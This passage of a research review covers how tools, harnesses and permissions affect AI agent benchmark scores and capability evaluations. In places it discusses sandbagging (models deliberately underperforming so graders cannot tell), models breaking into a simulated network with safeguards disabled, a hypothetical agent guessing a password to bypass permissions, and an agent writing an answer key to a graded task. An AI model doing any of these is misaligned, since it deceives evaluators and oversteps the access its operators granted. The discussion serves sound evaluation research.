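where $n$ is the number of tasks and $k$ the number of toolsets. The variances measure lasting differences between models ($\sigma_M^2$), models' strengths on particular tasks ($\sigma_{MI}^2$), models' strengths with particular toolsets ($\sigma_{MT}^2$), and everything else ($\sigma_e^2$). More tasks shrink every unwanted term except $\sigma_{MT}^2/k$. If $\sigma_{MT}^2$ were half of $\sigma_M^2$, for example, a benchmark with one toolset could never exceed a reliability of 0.67, while one with four toolsets could reach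 0.89. Hardy and colleagues found the same kind of limit for harnesses. On Online-Mind2Web, even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

The toolsets should also represent the range that the benchmark's users care about. For the shop, several teams could each write functions from the same job description without seeing the tasks, and a shell could be another toolset. The tasks should come from the shop's inbox rather than from any team's tools. Researchers could then record whether each task can be done directly, only with a workaround, or not at all with each toolset. This would show whether an interaction between model and toolset comes from missing tools or from tools that are awkward for some models to use.

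Each model should attempt each task more than once with each toolset, so that random variation is not mistaken for an interaction between model and toolset. The models should include some of nearly equal ability, since their ranking is most likely to change with the toolset.

Testing each combination on fewer tasks could offset the extra testing that more toolsets require. Bulut found that 25 tasks, each chosen to match the agent's estimated ability so far, gave ability estimates that correlated at 0.98 with estimates from all 500. This method requires knowing how hard each task is, which can change with the tools, as it does for the address task. Researchers would therefore have to estimate the difficulties for each toolset first, which would cancel some of the reduction in testing.

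A crossed test could also help explain why harness effects look so small on Bulut's two leaderboards. Agents on Terminal-Bench work through a shell, as many on SWE-bench do, so their toolsets may all cover nearly every task. If so, the small shares for harness and pair would be weak evidence about benchmarks with typed tools, where coverage can vary widely. Bulut did not measure coverage, so this is an inference, and the wide range of models would make those shares small in any case. Researchers could test the coverage explanation by adding typed toolsets with known gaps to a shell-based benchmark and recalculating the shares. One fixed toolset would still be enough to rank models if only the toolset's share grew, but if the interaction's share grew as well, the ranking would depend on whose tools the benchmark used.

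## What a failure shows when a tool may be missing

An agent that changes a delivery address shows that it can do so with the tools it had, but a failure shows much less. The agent may lack the skill, the shop may lack the tool, or the evaluator may have done too little elicitation, which is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, harness or further training. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, an evaluator who wants to deny that a model has a capability must rule out success under any set of conditions.

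A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a possible missing tool weakens the evidence. Suppose a skilled model completes a task in 90% of attempts if the tools suffice and never if they don't, while an unskilled model always fails. One success then settles the matter. If $q$ is the probability that the tools suffice, a failure is more likely from the unskilled model by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.9q}.$$

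A failure is 10 times as likely from the unskilled model as from the skilled one if the tools certainly suffice, but only 1.8 times as likely if the probability $q$ that they suffice is 0.5. More attempts add little evidence, because a tool missing from one attempt is missing from all of them. The skilled model fails all $n$ attempts with probability $(1-q) + q \times 0.1^n$, so the ratio between the two models' failure probabilities can never exceed $1/(1-q)$. With $q = 0.5$, even a thousand failures are only twice as likely from the unskilled model. An evaluator who checks the tools and raises $q$ to 0.95 raises that limit to 20. The same reasoning applies to poor elicitation if $q$ is the probability that the tools suffice and the evaluator elicited the model well.

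### Removing the tools a task needs

Evaluators rarely know $q$, but they can try to set it to zero by removing tools. A skilled agent should then notice that a tool is missing and stop. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, using tasks with fixed lists of tools from API-Bank, τ-bench, StableToolBench (a successor to ToolBench) and BFCL (a test of function calling).

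To decide which tools to remove, they had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt the original tasks. If $S_i^{(j)}$ is the set of tools that model $j$ used in a successful run of task $i$, the critical tools $C_i$ are those that appear in every such set. Removing them from the full list $\mathcal{T}_i$ leaves a reduced list $\mathcal{T}_i'$:

$$C_i = \bigcap_j S_i^{(j)}, \qquad \mathcal{T}_i' = \mathcal{T}_i \setminus C_i.$$

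If all three models had handled the broken kettle by searching the orders, reading one and issuing a refund, the agent under test would keep only the function for messaging the customer. Cheng and colleagues obtained 1,036 tasks that were supposed to be infeasible from 2,327 original tasks.

Three agents may all use the same tool out of habit rather than necessity, so two people experienced in building such agents checked a sample of 283 tasks. They judged whether any remaining tool could do the job of the removed ones, and settled their 12 disagreements by discussion. They confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were infeasible. In eight of the other 15, an equivalent tool remained. For example, one task had lost its dictionary but still had a wiki and a search engine. In two more, the user's message already contained what the removed tool would have looked up. They gave no clear reason for the last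 five.

Cheng and colleagues' selection rule is hard to reconcile with the success rates they report. They kept a task only if all three models had completed it, and kept 107 of τ-bench's 165 tasks (65%). Yet GPT-5.5 completed only 19.4% of the 165 when they scored it. The scored runs may have gone worse because the prompt told models to consider stopping, or the earlier runs may have been held to a looser standard of success. If the standard was looser, some of the "critical" tools would come from runs that had not really succeeded.

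Nine models then received the reduced lists, with an instruction to reply only with "STOP" and a reason if a required tool was missing. The false continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which a model did not stop. These are averages over the four benchmarks for five of the models:

| Model | Success on original tasks | False continue rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
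| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

The smallest and largest Qwen models score about one point apart on the original tasks and 29 points apart on the infeasible ones. A benchmark with only feasible tasks would show almost none of this difference. Runs that continued and failed used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped early.

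A model can easily get a low false continue rate by stopping too often, and one that always stopped would score a perfect 0%. The lowest rate, 2.6%, came from pairing Qwen3.5-122B as planner with GPT-OSS-120B as executor. Alone, Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of the infeasible tasks and GPT-OSS-120B on 24.3%. Cheng and colleagues ran the pairs only on infeasible tasks, so the number of feasible tasks this pair would have refused is unknown.

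### Correct answers without the tools

Some of the agents that continued gave correct answers, even though the tools they supposedly needed were gone. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 of these cases by hand. In 91, the agent had answered without calling any required tool. The researchers suspect that the models had memorized answers from the benchmarks, which are public.

It is unclear how often this happened. A table in the paper lists between 223 and 678 infeasible tasks per model as correctly completed, but these counts match the number of tasks each model continued at all. For example, GPT-5.5 continued on 23.8% of the 445 infeasible BFCL tasks, or 106, the same number listed as correct completions. It is implausible that every continued run was correct, given how often the same models failed with all their tools. The hand-checked cases are therefore better evidence than the table.

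A model that defines a word without a dictionary may know the word rather than have memorized the benchmark's answer. Guo and colleagues found that most problems their image agents solved with tools could also be solved without them. Whether a model needs a tool for looking up information depends on what it already knows, so removing the tool can make a task infeasible for one model and not for another. Knowledge can't replace a tool that changes something, such as one that records a refund in the shop's database.

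The prompt told models not to replace missing tools with their own knowledge and not to try workarounds with unrelated tools. A correct answer from memory therefore counts as an error here, although most benchmarks would give it full marks. Some help that a user might welcome also counts as an error. For example, the largest Qwen model stopped less often when it reasoned at length, partly because it tended to suggest outside services that the user could try. The false continue rate therefore measures whether models follow an unusual rule as well as whether they notice that tools are missing.

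### Certifying that a task is impossible

A designer can use one reference solution to prove that a task is possible, but to prove it impossible, she has to rule out every sequence of tool calls and every useful fact the model might already know. Cheng and colleagues' annotators did a simpler check, looking for substitutes among the remaining tools. If they missed an unusual combination that works, the true share of infeasible tasks is lower than 94.7%.

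Even a small share of wrong labels matters for the best models. If 5.3% of the 1,036 tasks were feasible after all, about 55 would be mislabeled. GPT-5.5 continued on 223 tasks, so up to a quarter of its apparent errors could have been correct decisions. For Qwen3.5-9B, which continued on 678, the figure is at most 8%.

In a small environment, a designer can sometimes prove that a task is impossible instead of asking for a judgment. Only one of the shop's four functions, the refund, changes the order database, and its code never writes to the address field, so no model can complete the address task. This proof works because there are few functions and the task requires a specific change to the database. It would not work for a question whose answer a model might already know, and it would be much harder for an agent with a shell, because the agent can write programs that the designer never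 considered. Cheng and colleagues similarly restrict their method to fixed tool lists, because an agent that can find other tools may get around the removal of one.

### Substitutes, and tools the agent must find

A failed run can result from either of two weaknesses. The agent may carry on when nothing can replace a missing tool, or it may overlook a replacement that exists. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) test for these separately by asking models for plans or next steps without executing them. They made each of 100 tasks unsolvable in four ways, one of which was removing a tool, and counted only a refusal as correct. In another 300 cases, an important tool returns an error, and the model should switch to a designated substitute in the tool list.

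| Model | Refused when a tool was missing | Switched when a substitute existed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 7% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 44.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have nearly opposite strengths. Sonnet usually found the substitute but seldom refused, perhaps because it looks for another way whether or not one exists. Gemini usually refused when it should, but when a tool broke, it called the same tool again in 24.3% of cases and chose another tool that wasn't the substitute in 28.3%. Sonnet would therefore score higher than Gemini on a benchmark that supplied substitutes, but lower on one that rewarded refusals.

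The models never carried out their plans. If they had, a model that failed to refuse might still have noticed the missing tool after its first failed call. This design also has the certification problem, because a plan with a valid way around the missing tool would count as wrong.

In a third design, the missing tools exist, but the agent has to find them. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 27 basic types of tool for browsing, searching, handling files, interpreting media and running code, and full internet access. In 57 of the 437 tasks, the agent must discover a more specialized tool. In one of these, a user wants every available year of China's GDP data and a statistical forecast for 2023, so the agent needs to find the World Bank's online data tools and combine them with its own code. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the agent can obtain the affordance from its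 current position. Xi and colleagues verified that the tasks are solvable with the basic tools, so a missing tool is unlikely to explain a failure unless an online service has since changed.

In another version, the agent received the specialized tools at the start. GPT-5 averaged 53.6% with the tools supplied and 46.8% when it had to find them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 33.3% and 26.9%. With so few tasks, each difference could be due to chance, though the two are about the same size. GPT-5 still failed almost half the time when it had the tools, so most of its failures came from later steps, such as combining tools or calling them correctly.

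Across AgentGym2's wider set of tool-use tasks, the most common type of failure, at 24.7%, was overconfidence, where the model trusted what it already believed instead of looking for a tool to check it. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the same habit of answering from memory produced correct answers.

### Low scores in safety evaluations

Before a developer releases a model, safety evaluators often want to show that it can't do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network. Their evidence is a low score, which a missing tool could also cause. The missing tool, which would make the model look worse in a ranking, makes it look safer in this kind of evaluation.

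In Mak and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 scored below 50% on TheAgentCompany with typed tools and well above 50% with a shell. If a developer had set a danger threshold of 50% on a test with similar results, the choice of tools would have determined whether the model crossed it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, treats supplying tools as part of elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists access to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet alongside better prompts, better harnesses and picking the best of several answers. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would. Its checklist includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot study, making sure the agent has suitable external tools, and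 finding and fixing egregious failures. Each of these steps raises $q$ in the calculation above.

Deciding which failures to fix is harder. Some are spurious, meaning they have little to do with the model's skill and have a simple fix that would help on almost any task. Examples include a crashed server, instructions that the harness cut off by mistake, and a missing command line. The evaluator can fix these problems and rerun the task. But if a model keeps misunderstanding a technical subject, and neither prompting nor training helps, the failure should count against it.

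A missing specialized tool can fall between these cases. A command line is useful for nearly every task, but a function that reads one awkward website may help with only one, and an evaluator who writes such a function for every test task is tailoring the agent to the test. She can instead improve the tools on separate practice tasks and accept the failures that remain on the test. If she would rather overestimate the model than underestimate it, she can also change the tools to fix those failures. In either case, another person can read the transcripts of the failed runs and check how she classified them.

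A model can score much lower in a standard setup than in another one, even when nothing has obviously gone wrong. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from two of GAIA's difficulty levels. On the harder level, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a simple loop and 84% in a harness that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. These figures exclude attempts spoiled by a software fault at the model's provider. Counting those attempts as wrong reduces the gap between the model's best and worst harnesses from 28 points to 14. GPT-5.5, which the fault did not affect, varied by only 6 points across harnesses.

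Before running the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. If so, underestimation would become less of a problem as models improved. With the spoiled attempts removed, the gaps between the best and worst harness for three Claude models were:

| Questions | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier level | 25 points | 13 points | 3 points |
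| Harder level | 26 points | 22 points | 28 points |

The prediction was correct for the easier questions but wrong for the harder ones. The harder questions are more like dangerous-capability tests, where it is also unclear whether a model will succeed.

Tools may account for part of the 28 points. The simple loop had an interactive web browser, while the other two harnesses had a web search tool and a text editor. Those two had identical tools and improved Opus 4.7's odds of success over the simple loop by similar amounts across both levels. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with the simple loop mix the effects of the harness and the tools.

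According to Starace, the research organization METR treats its published estimates of the length of tasks AI agents can complete as reasonable lower bounds, because better elicitation could raise them. An evaluator needs an upper bound to conclude that a model can't do more.

Whether a failed test sets an upper bound on what people could do with a model depends on who might use it. If the evaluators have more skill, more time and better tools than a lone criminal, their failure suggests that the criminal would fail too. AISI likewise relates its results to malicious users who differ in technical skill, expertise and computing power. This reasoning fails when a developer publishes a model's weights, because no evaluation team can match everyone who will later modify the model or write tools for it. If the model stays on the developer's servers, evaluators can limit their claim to the current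 deployment and repeat the test when tools improve.

Better tools also don't help if a model fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Further training on similar tasks may remove the behavior if the model also sandbags during training and the training penalizes it. Training can't penalize sandbagging if the graders can't tell a deliberately mediocre attempt from the model's best.

### When a test gives too much access

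Evaluators can also give an agent more than they intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra extra starting access in Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks. It also notes that no security team was watching the network. The model broke in on all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

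These runs show that the model can find and carry out an attack from the position it was given, but not how often it would succeed from the position AISI intended. The error makes a success weaker evidence about the intended test, though it would have made a failure stronger evidence of inability. Evaluators can therefore be deliberately generous with tools and access when they want to show that a model can't do something, but to predict how it will perform in a particular deployment, they should give it the tools and access it will have there.

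GPT-6 Astra's results include a spurious failure. The model succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI's phrase "every completed run" matters because counting the stopped run as a failure would lower the success rate to 92%.

Zero Energy also had no reference solution. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a network with no deliberately planted route to compromise. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, nobody could have told whether the model lacked the skill or the network had no way in. The two Astra models showed that a way in existed, at least with the extra access. If GPT-5.6 Sol started with the same access and tools, the goal was reachable, and its failures were due to its skill or its elicitation.

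## Agents that make their own tools

A benchmark's designers can let the agent add its own tools instead of trying to supply them all in advance. In tool creation, an agent writes a new function, gives it a name and declared inputs, and saves it for itself or another agent to reuse. An agent that could do this in the shop might write the missing address-changing function.

### Tools, one-off code and skills

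An agent with a shell often writes code without creating a tool in this sense. For example, it might write ten lines to find everyone who bought a recalled kettle, run them once and never need them again. *CUAWright* (2026) reports that on OSWorld 2, a test of desktop work, GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one code file in 84.8% of the tasks, but used only 192 of the 776 files (24.7%) more than once. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, says that tool creation is most valuable when it turns one-off solutions into reusable ones, but that unchecked new tools can make an agent less reliable.

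A skill is a folder that an agent can load, consisting mainly of written instructions. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 767,430 downloadable skills and found that 59.9% contained only the instruction file. A skill might tell the shop agent how to decide whether a kettle is still under warranty, but instructions alone would not let the agent change an address. A skill can also include scripts, so skills and tools overlap.

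An agent can also look for tools that somebody else has written, though this works only if a suitable tool already exists. *SciToolAgent-Evo* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts an agent with part of a collection of about 500 scientific tools and tests whether it notices that it lacks a tool and requests a suitable one from the rest.

Tool creation with language models dates mainly from three papers published in 2023. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, one model writes a function for a type of problem and a cheaper model then uses it. *CREATOR* separates designing a general tool from deciding how to apply it to a specific problem. *Voyager* describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and builds a library of programs that work.

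### From a research paper to a working tool

The systems in the first two of those papers wrote simple functions from scratch and could not install software or run commands on a machine. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) focuses on tools for medical research, which often depend on large programs and trained models that other scientists have published. It introduces ToolMaker, which turns the code behind a scientific paper into a function that an agent can call.

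A person gives ToolMaker a one-sentence task description, the address of the code repository, and a list of inputs with an example value for each. An agent running on GPT-4o then downloads the repository into an isolated environment, reads the documentation and installs whatever the code needs. ToolMaker saves a snapshot of the installed system. Next, the agent explores the code, then plans and writes a function for the task, and ToolMaker runs it on the example inputs.

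The model has no correct output to compare against, so it judges whether the result looks plausible and whether the run produced errors. If it finds a problem, the agent examines the files left by the failed run, diagnoses the cause and rewrites the function. ToolMaker restores the snapshot before trying again. In one task, the agent had to make a tool that trains a classifier on images of tissue samples. It needed nine rounds of correction, during which it worked out that the tool first had to extract numerical features from the images.

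Wölflein and colleagues tested ToolMaker on 15 tasks, most of them medical, using 42 sets of test inputs and 124 unit tests (small programs that check a function's output). The agent saw none of the tests, and a tool counted as correct only if it passed every test for its task. ToolMaker made 12 correct tools. OpenHands, a general software engineering agent using the same model and much of the same prompt, made three. In seven of OpenHands's 12 failures, its installation script crashed.

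ToolMaker cost an average of $0.94 per attempted tool, and OpenHands $0.15. Per correct tool, the cost was about $1.18 for ToolMaker and $0.74 for OpenHands. But OpenHands succeeded only on three easy tools, which were also among the cheapest for ToolMaker.

One of ToolMaker's three failures came from an unrepresentative example. The tool it made to analyze protein sequences failed on a sequence with a placeholder for an unknown part. The example input had no placeholder. When the researchers added one and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed every test. A tool that an agent makes can therefore still depend on how well a person specifies it.

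Wölflein and colleagues included only repositories they had managed to install and use themselves. Like a reference solution, this check rules out an unusable repository as the cause of a failure. It also narrows the benchmark, so the 80% success rate may not hold for code that is out of date or poorly documented.

### Scoring the tool separately from the task

ToolMaker's tests show whether a tool works, but not whether an agent can complete a larger job with it. If an agent makes its own tool and then fails the job, the final score doesn't show whether the tool was faulty or the agent used it badly. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to separate these causes, with 86 MCP servers containing 508 tools, 2,150 tasks and 9,441 unit tests.

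The model gets a plain-language description of what a server should do. It first has to decide which tools are needed and what inputs they take, and then write the code. With $x$ for the description, $s$ for the tools' interface and $e$ for the code, the benchmark treats this as

$$P(s, e \mid x) = P(s \mid x)\,P(e \mid s).$$

The scoring has four levels. The first checks the format and whether the server starts, the second compares the interface with that of the original tools, and the third runs the unit tests, including some with invalid or extreme inputs. At the fourth, a fixed agent based on Qwen3-14B attempts the tasks once with the new tools and once with the originals. Because the same agent uses every toolset, differences in its results reflect how good the tools are for that agent, rather than how well their makers use tools.

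Xia and colleagues tested each model in two ways. In the first, it wrote everything in a single pass. In the second, it worked as an agent for up to ten steps and could run its code and repair it. These are the results for three of the models, with every score except the first on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

| Model and method | Servers that start | Interface match | Strict unit tests | Usefulness in tasks |
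|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, single pass | 75.9% | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.1, with repair | 94.1% | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, single pass | 14.0% | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with repair | 97.7% | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, single pass | 20.9% | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o, with repair | 53.1% | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

When Gemini 3 Flash could run and repair its code, it nearly always produced a server that started and offered roughly the right tools, but the tools' functions scored only 0.26 on the strict tests, so a list of the tools would overstate what they can do. Gemini made worse tools than GPT-4o in a single pass but far better ones with repair, so the ranking of tool makers depends on what they are allowed to do while making the tools.

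The last column is a rough guide at best, because it isn't a plain success rate. If $s_{\text{ref}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ are the scores that a judging model gives the fixed agent's work with the original and new tools, the paper defines usefulness on one task as

$$\frac{1 - s_{\text{ref}}}{1 - s_{\text{new}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Scores of 0.8 with the original tools and 0.6 with the new ones give about 0.5. But if the original tools earn a perfect score, the formula gives zero however good the new ones are.

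The number of tools an agent creates is also a poor measure of success. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which scores each created tool separately, describes an agent that made 15 tools over nine sessions, including duplicates, trivial functions and tools that broke easily.

### Skills that models write for themselves

Writing good instructions is also hard for models. SkillsBench has 87 tasks in fields such as finance, natural science and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, first without skills and then with expert-written skills. The average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

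The skills had to teach a method for a class of problems without containing the answer to the task. In one task, agents had to use river data to find places at risk of flooding. Agents without skills usually chose an unsuitable statistical method and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the standard method and the functions for applying it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time. The skill supplied knowledge that the agents had failed to apply on their own, but gave them no new permissions or data.

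For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the model write its own skills. In one session, the model read the task and wrote the skills, but was told not to solve the task directly. In a second session, it attempted the task with only those skills.

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Expert-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
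| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered the success rate in all three cases. To find out why, Li and colleagues read a small set of runs chosen for their extreme results. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second session never opened the skills. With Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial, and writing the skill sometimes left no room for the task. In one run, the first session produced a correct file but put it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task.

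Some of the skills the agent used contained mistakes. One contained a confident claim that a 3D scan was in millimeters, and the agent's answer was wrong by a factor of 1,000. Li and colleagues later changed the grader to also accept that reading of the units, so this is a less clear example of a mistake. In the clearest success, the agent had explored the environment that the grader would check during the first session and written what amounted to an answer key.

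These findings don't fully explain the drop. A skill that the agent never opens shouldn't change its score, yet Codex and Gemini CLI lost more than 11 points. A few missing runs could explain about one point of Codex's loss and three of Gemini's. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills, cites an earlier version of the benchmark in which self-written skills lowered scores by an average of only 1.3 points. The evidence that models gain nothing from writing their own skills in this way is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lose ten points.

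Expert-written skills can lose some of their benefit too. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that success on SkillsBench tasks fell substantially when agents had to decide for themselves which skills to load and find the useful ones among others.

Models also gain more from tools written by a stronger model than from their own. Lou and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 each write browser tools for the same simulated forum. GPT-5's tools raised the success rate of the much weaker GPT-5-nano from 17.5% to 29.8%, but raised GPT-5's own rate only from 47.4% to 48.2%. When GPT-5 used the tools that GPT-4o had written, its rate fell to 37.7%. If one model writes the tools and another uses them, the score partly measures how well the first model writes tools.

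### Making tools during the task

The agents in SkillsBench wrote their skills before starting work, so they could not know what would cause trouble. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, let an agent write tools while it solves a programming problem. They started with mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness with only a shell, and told the model that it could save scripts as tools. After every step, a message prompted it to review its work and consider whether a new tool would help.

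One of the resulting tools edits a file and warns the agent if the text to be replaced isn't there. A common shell command for the same job reports success even when it has changed nothing. Another tool displays library catalog records stored in a specialized format. An agent can do both jobs with a shell and enough code, so these tools mainly make it more reliable at things it could already do.

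On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, all four models scored higher with tool creation:

| Model | Shell only | With tool creation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

Xia and colleagues took the shell-only scores from earlier published runs, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gains. They also compared self-made tools with hand-crafted ones on SWE-bench Pro, where the self-made tools were at least roughly as good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45.8% when it could make its own tools and 43.6% in SWE-agent, a harness with hand-written tools for viewing and editing files.

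A smaller experiment with 50 tasks raises doubts about whether the tools produced the gains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% of these tasks without tool creation and 64% when the opening instructions invited it to make tools. Adding the message after each step raised the success rate to 76%, although the average number of tools per task rose only from 2.9 to 3.3. Xia and colleagues think the message led the agent to make more suitable tools. Regular prompts to review its work might also have helped the agent in ways unrelated to tools.

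Mak and colleagues, by contrast, detected no gain when agents with a shell saved tools for later tasks. The two results are compatible. Both kinds of agent could already write any script they needed, so saved tools could offer at most convenience. Live-SWE-agent also made tools for the problem it was working on, whereas Mak and colleagues' agents had to guess what later tasks would need. About half of the tools those agents made for TheAgentCompany were never reused in later tasks.

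### What the score then measures

A benchmark that allows tool creation no longer penalizes an agent simply because a designer forgot a function. But the agent now has to notice the gap, write a working function and then use it correctly. In the formula $S = dp + rw$ from the discussion of coverage, a tool that the agent writes is a workaround, and $w$ is the success rate on tasks that need one. Suppose that every such task requires a new tool. If the agent produces a working tool with probability $b$ and then completes the task with it with probability $u$,

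$$w = b\,u.$$

An agent that writes a good tool 90% of the time and uses it well 50% of the time ($b = 0.9$, $u = 0.5$) completes 45% of these tasks. So does an agent with those rates reversed ($b = 0.5$, $u = 0.9$), though a company with a programmer who can write the tools would prefer the second agent. Tool-Genesis can distinguish such agents by their tool-making ability because it tests the tools directly and gives them to a fixed user. Live-SWE-agent, as its creators say, evaluates tool creation and problem solving jointly.

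Whether this matters depends on what the benchmark is for. SWE-bench measures programming, so rewarding an agent for programming a tool barely changes what it measures. In a customer service benchmark, an agent with poor judgment about refunds could, by programming its own tools, outscore one that handles customers better. In Messick's terms, programming skill would then be a source of construct-irrelevant variance, as the missing tool was.

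Even on programming tasks, making tools and solving problems are different abilities. When Xia and colleagues tried Live-SWE-agent with GPT-5-nano on the 50 tasks, the model's success rate fell from 44% to 14%. It didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. GPT-5-mini's rate went from 60% to 58%, so the gap between the two models grew from 16 points to 44. Xia and colleagues propose Live-SWE-agent as a common standard for comparing models fairly, but like any standard harness, it would suit some models better than others.

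When an agent saves tools from one task to the next, its result on the fiftieth task can depend on a tool it wrote during the third, including any mistake in that tool. The tasks are then no longer independent trials, and a different order could produce a different score. To measure how much the order matters, researchers would have to run the whole benchmark several times with the tasks shuffled.

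### What an agent can build from

Letting an agent make its own tools raises the limit on what it can do but doesn't remove it. Suppose the shop's designers let the agent write and run code. The order system already accepts address changes from other programs, and the agent's account has permission to make them, but nobody has written a tool for changing an address. The agent reads the system's documentation, writes a short function and changes the address. The task, which no model could complete with the four original tools, now tests whether the agent can program.

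Now suppose the account is allowed to read orders and issue refunds but not to edit customer details. The agent writes the same function, and the order system rejects the request. Better code wouldn't help, because the system checks the account's permissions, and someone at the shop has to grant the missing one. An agent could change the address by guessing a manager's password, but that would be breaking into the shop's system, which a customer service benchmark isn't meant to reward.

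Benchmarks of tool creation tend to leave such cases out. In the last stage of filtering for Tool-Genesis, Xia, Hu and colleagues cut the number of servers from 121 to 86. They removed those that required outside credentials, such as a password or a paid access key, and those that were too risky or difficult to run in isolation. The filter makes the tests safe and repeatable, but the results provide little evidence of how agents perform when access is the main obstacle.

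An agent may lack information that it can't get by writing a tool, just as it may lack permission. If a customer asks when a kettle will be back in stock and the supplier's delivery dates are not in any system the agent can reach, no program can work them out. Wölflein and colleagues give privacy as one reason for building on published code. A hospital may not be able to share the patient records needed to develop a diagnostic tool from scratch, but researchers with access to such records may have published a trained model. An agent that can download the model can make a useful tool without seeing the records.

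That download requires a network connection, and running the model may require special hardware. SkillsBench gives each task between one and four processor cores, 2 to 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor. Its task files also state whether the agent has full internet access, access only to named sites, or none. Some of ToolMaker's tasks involve graphics processors and large downloads, so an agent with the skill to build those tools might still fail under SkillsBench's limits because it lacked the necessary hardware or network access.

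Time and money also limit what an agent can build. Live-SWE-agent stops after 250 steps or $3 per problem, so building a tool leaves fewer steps for solving the problem. A tool that would be worth building for a hundred tasks may not be worth it when the agent has only one.

Some work also needs equipment. ToolMaker can turn published code into a program that analyzes a tissue image, but somebody still has to take the sample, prepare it and put it under a microscope. Wölflein and colleagues acknowledge that the need for physical experiments still limits fully autonomous science. An agent could write software to control a laboratory robot, but only if the laboratory has one and lets the agent use it.

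## How models generate tool environments

An agent that writes its own tools still depends on the data, permissions and rules the designers gave it. A model can instead generate the whole environment, including those parts, before any agent starts work. Most systems that do this are built to train agents rather than test them. Agents learn to use tools partly by trial and error, which takes many more practice environments than people have written by hand.

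To generate a tool environment, a model needs a domain, such as online retail. It then has to produce the tools, the customer and order records they act on, and the rules for how those records change when an agent calls a tool. The agent also needs tasks, and a grader has to decide whether it has completed them.

Systems differ most in how they apply the rules for how an agent's actions change the environment. In simulation, a language model applies them while the agent works. When the agent asks for a refund, the model reads the refund function's description and some notes about the order, then makes up a response. In program synthesis, a model writes code and fills a database beforehand, so a refund runs an ordinary function without a model. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls the first method neural synthesis and the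 second symbolic synthesis. In the formal description of the agent loop, $e_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid e_t, a_t)$, $T$ is a model in simulation and a program in program synthesis.

### Tools that a model simulates

ToolEmu (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of simulation and, unlike most later systems, was built for testing. GPT-4 made up the tools' responses, so researchers could look for risky behavior, such as an unwanted bank transfer, without building banking software or moving real money.

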